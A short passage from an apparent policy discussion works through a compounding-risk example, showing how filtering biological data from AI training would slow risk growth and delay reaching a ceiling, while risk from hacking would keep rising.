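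Filtering would still help if it only partly succeeded. Suppose half of each 2 per cent step in the example comes from biology and half from hacking, and filtering removes the biological half, so each release adds 1 per cent. The risk after three years is then 135 instead of 181, and a ceiling of 150 first stops the 41st release rather than the 21st. Filtering would give defenders two more years, but the risk from hacking would keep rising during that time.
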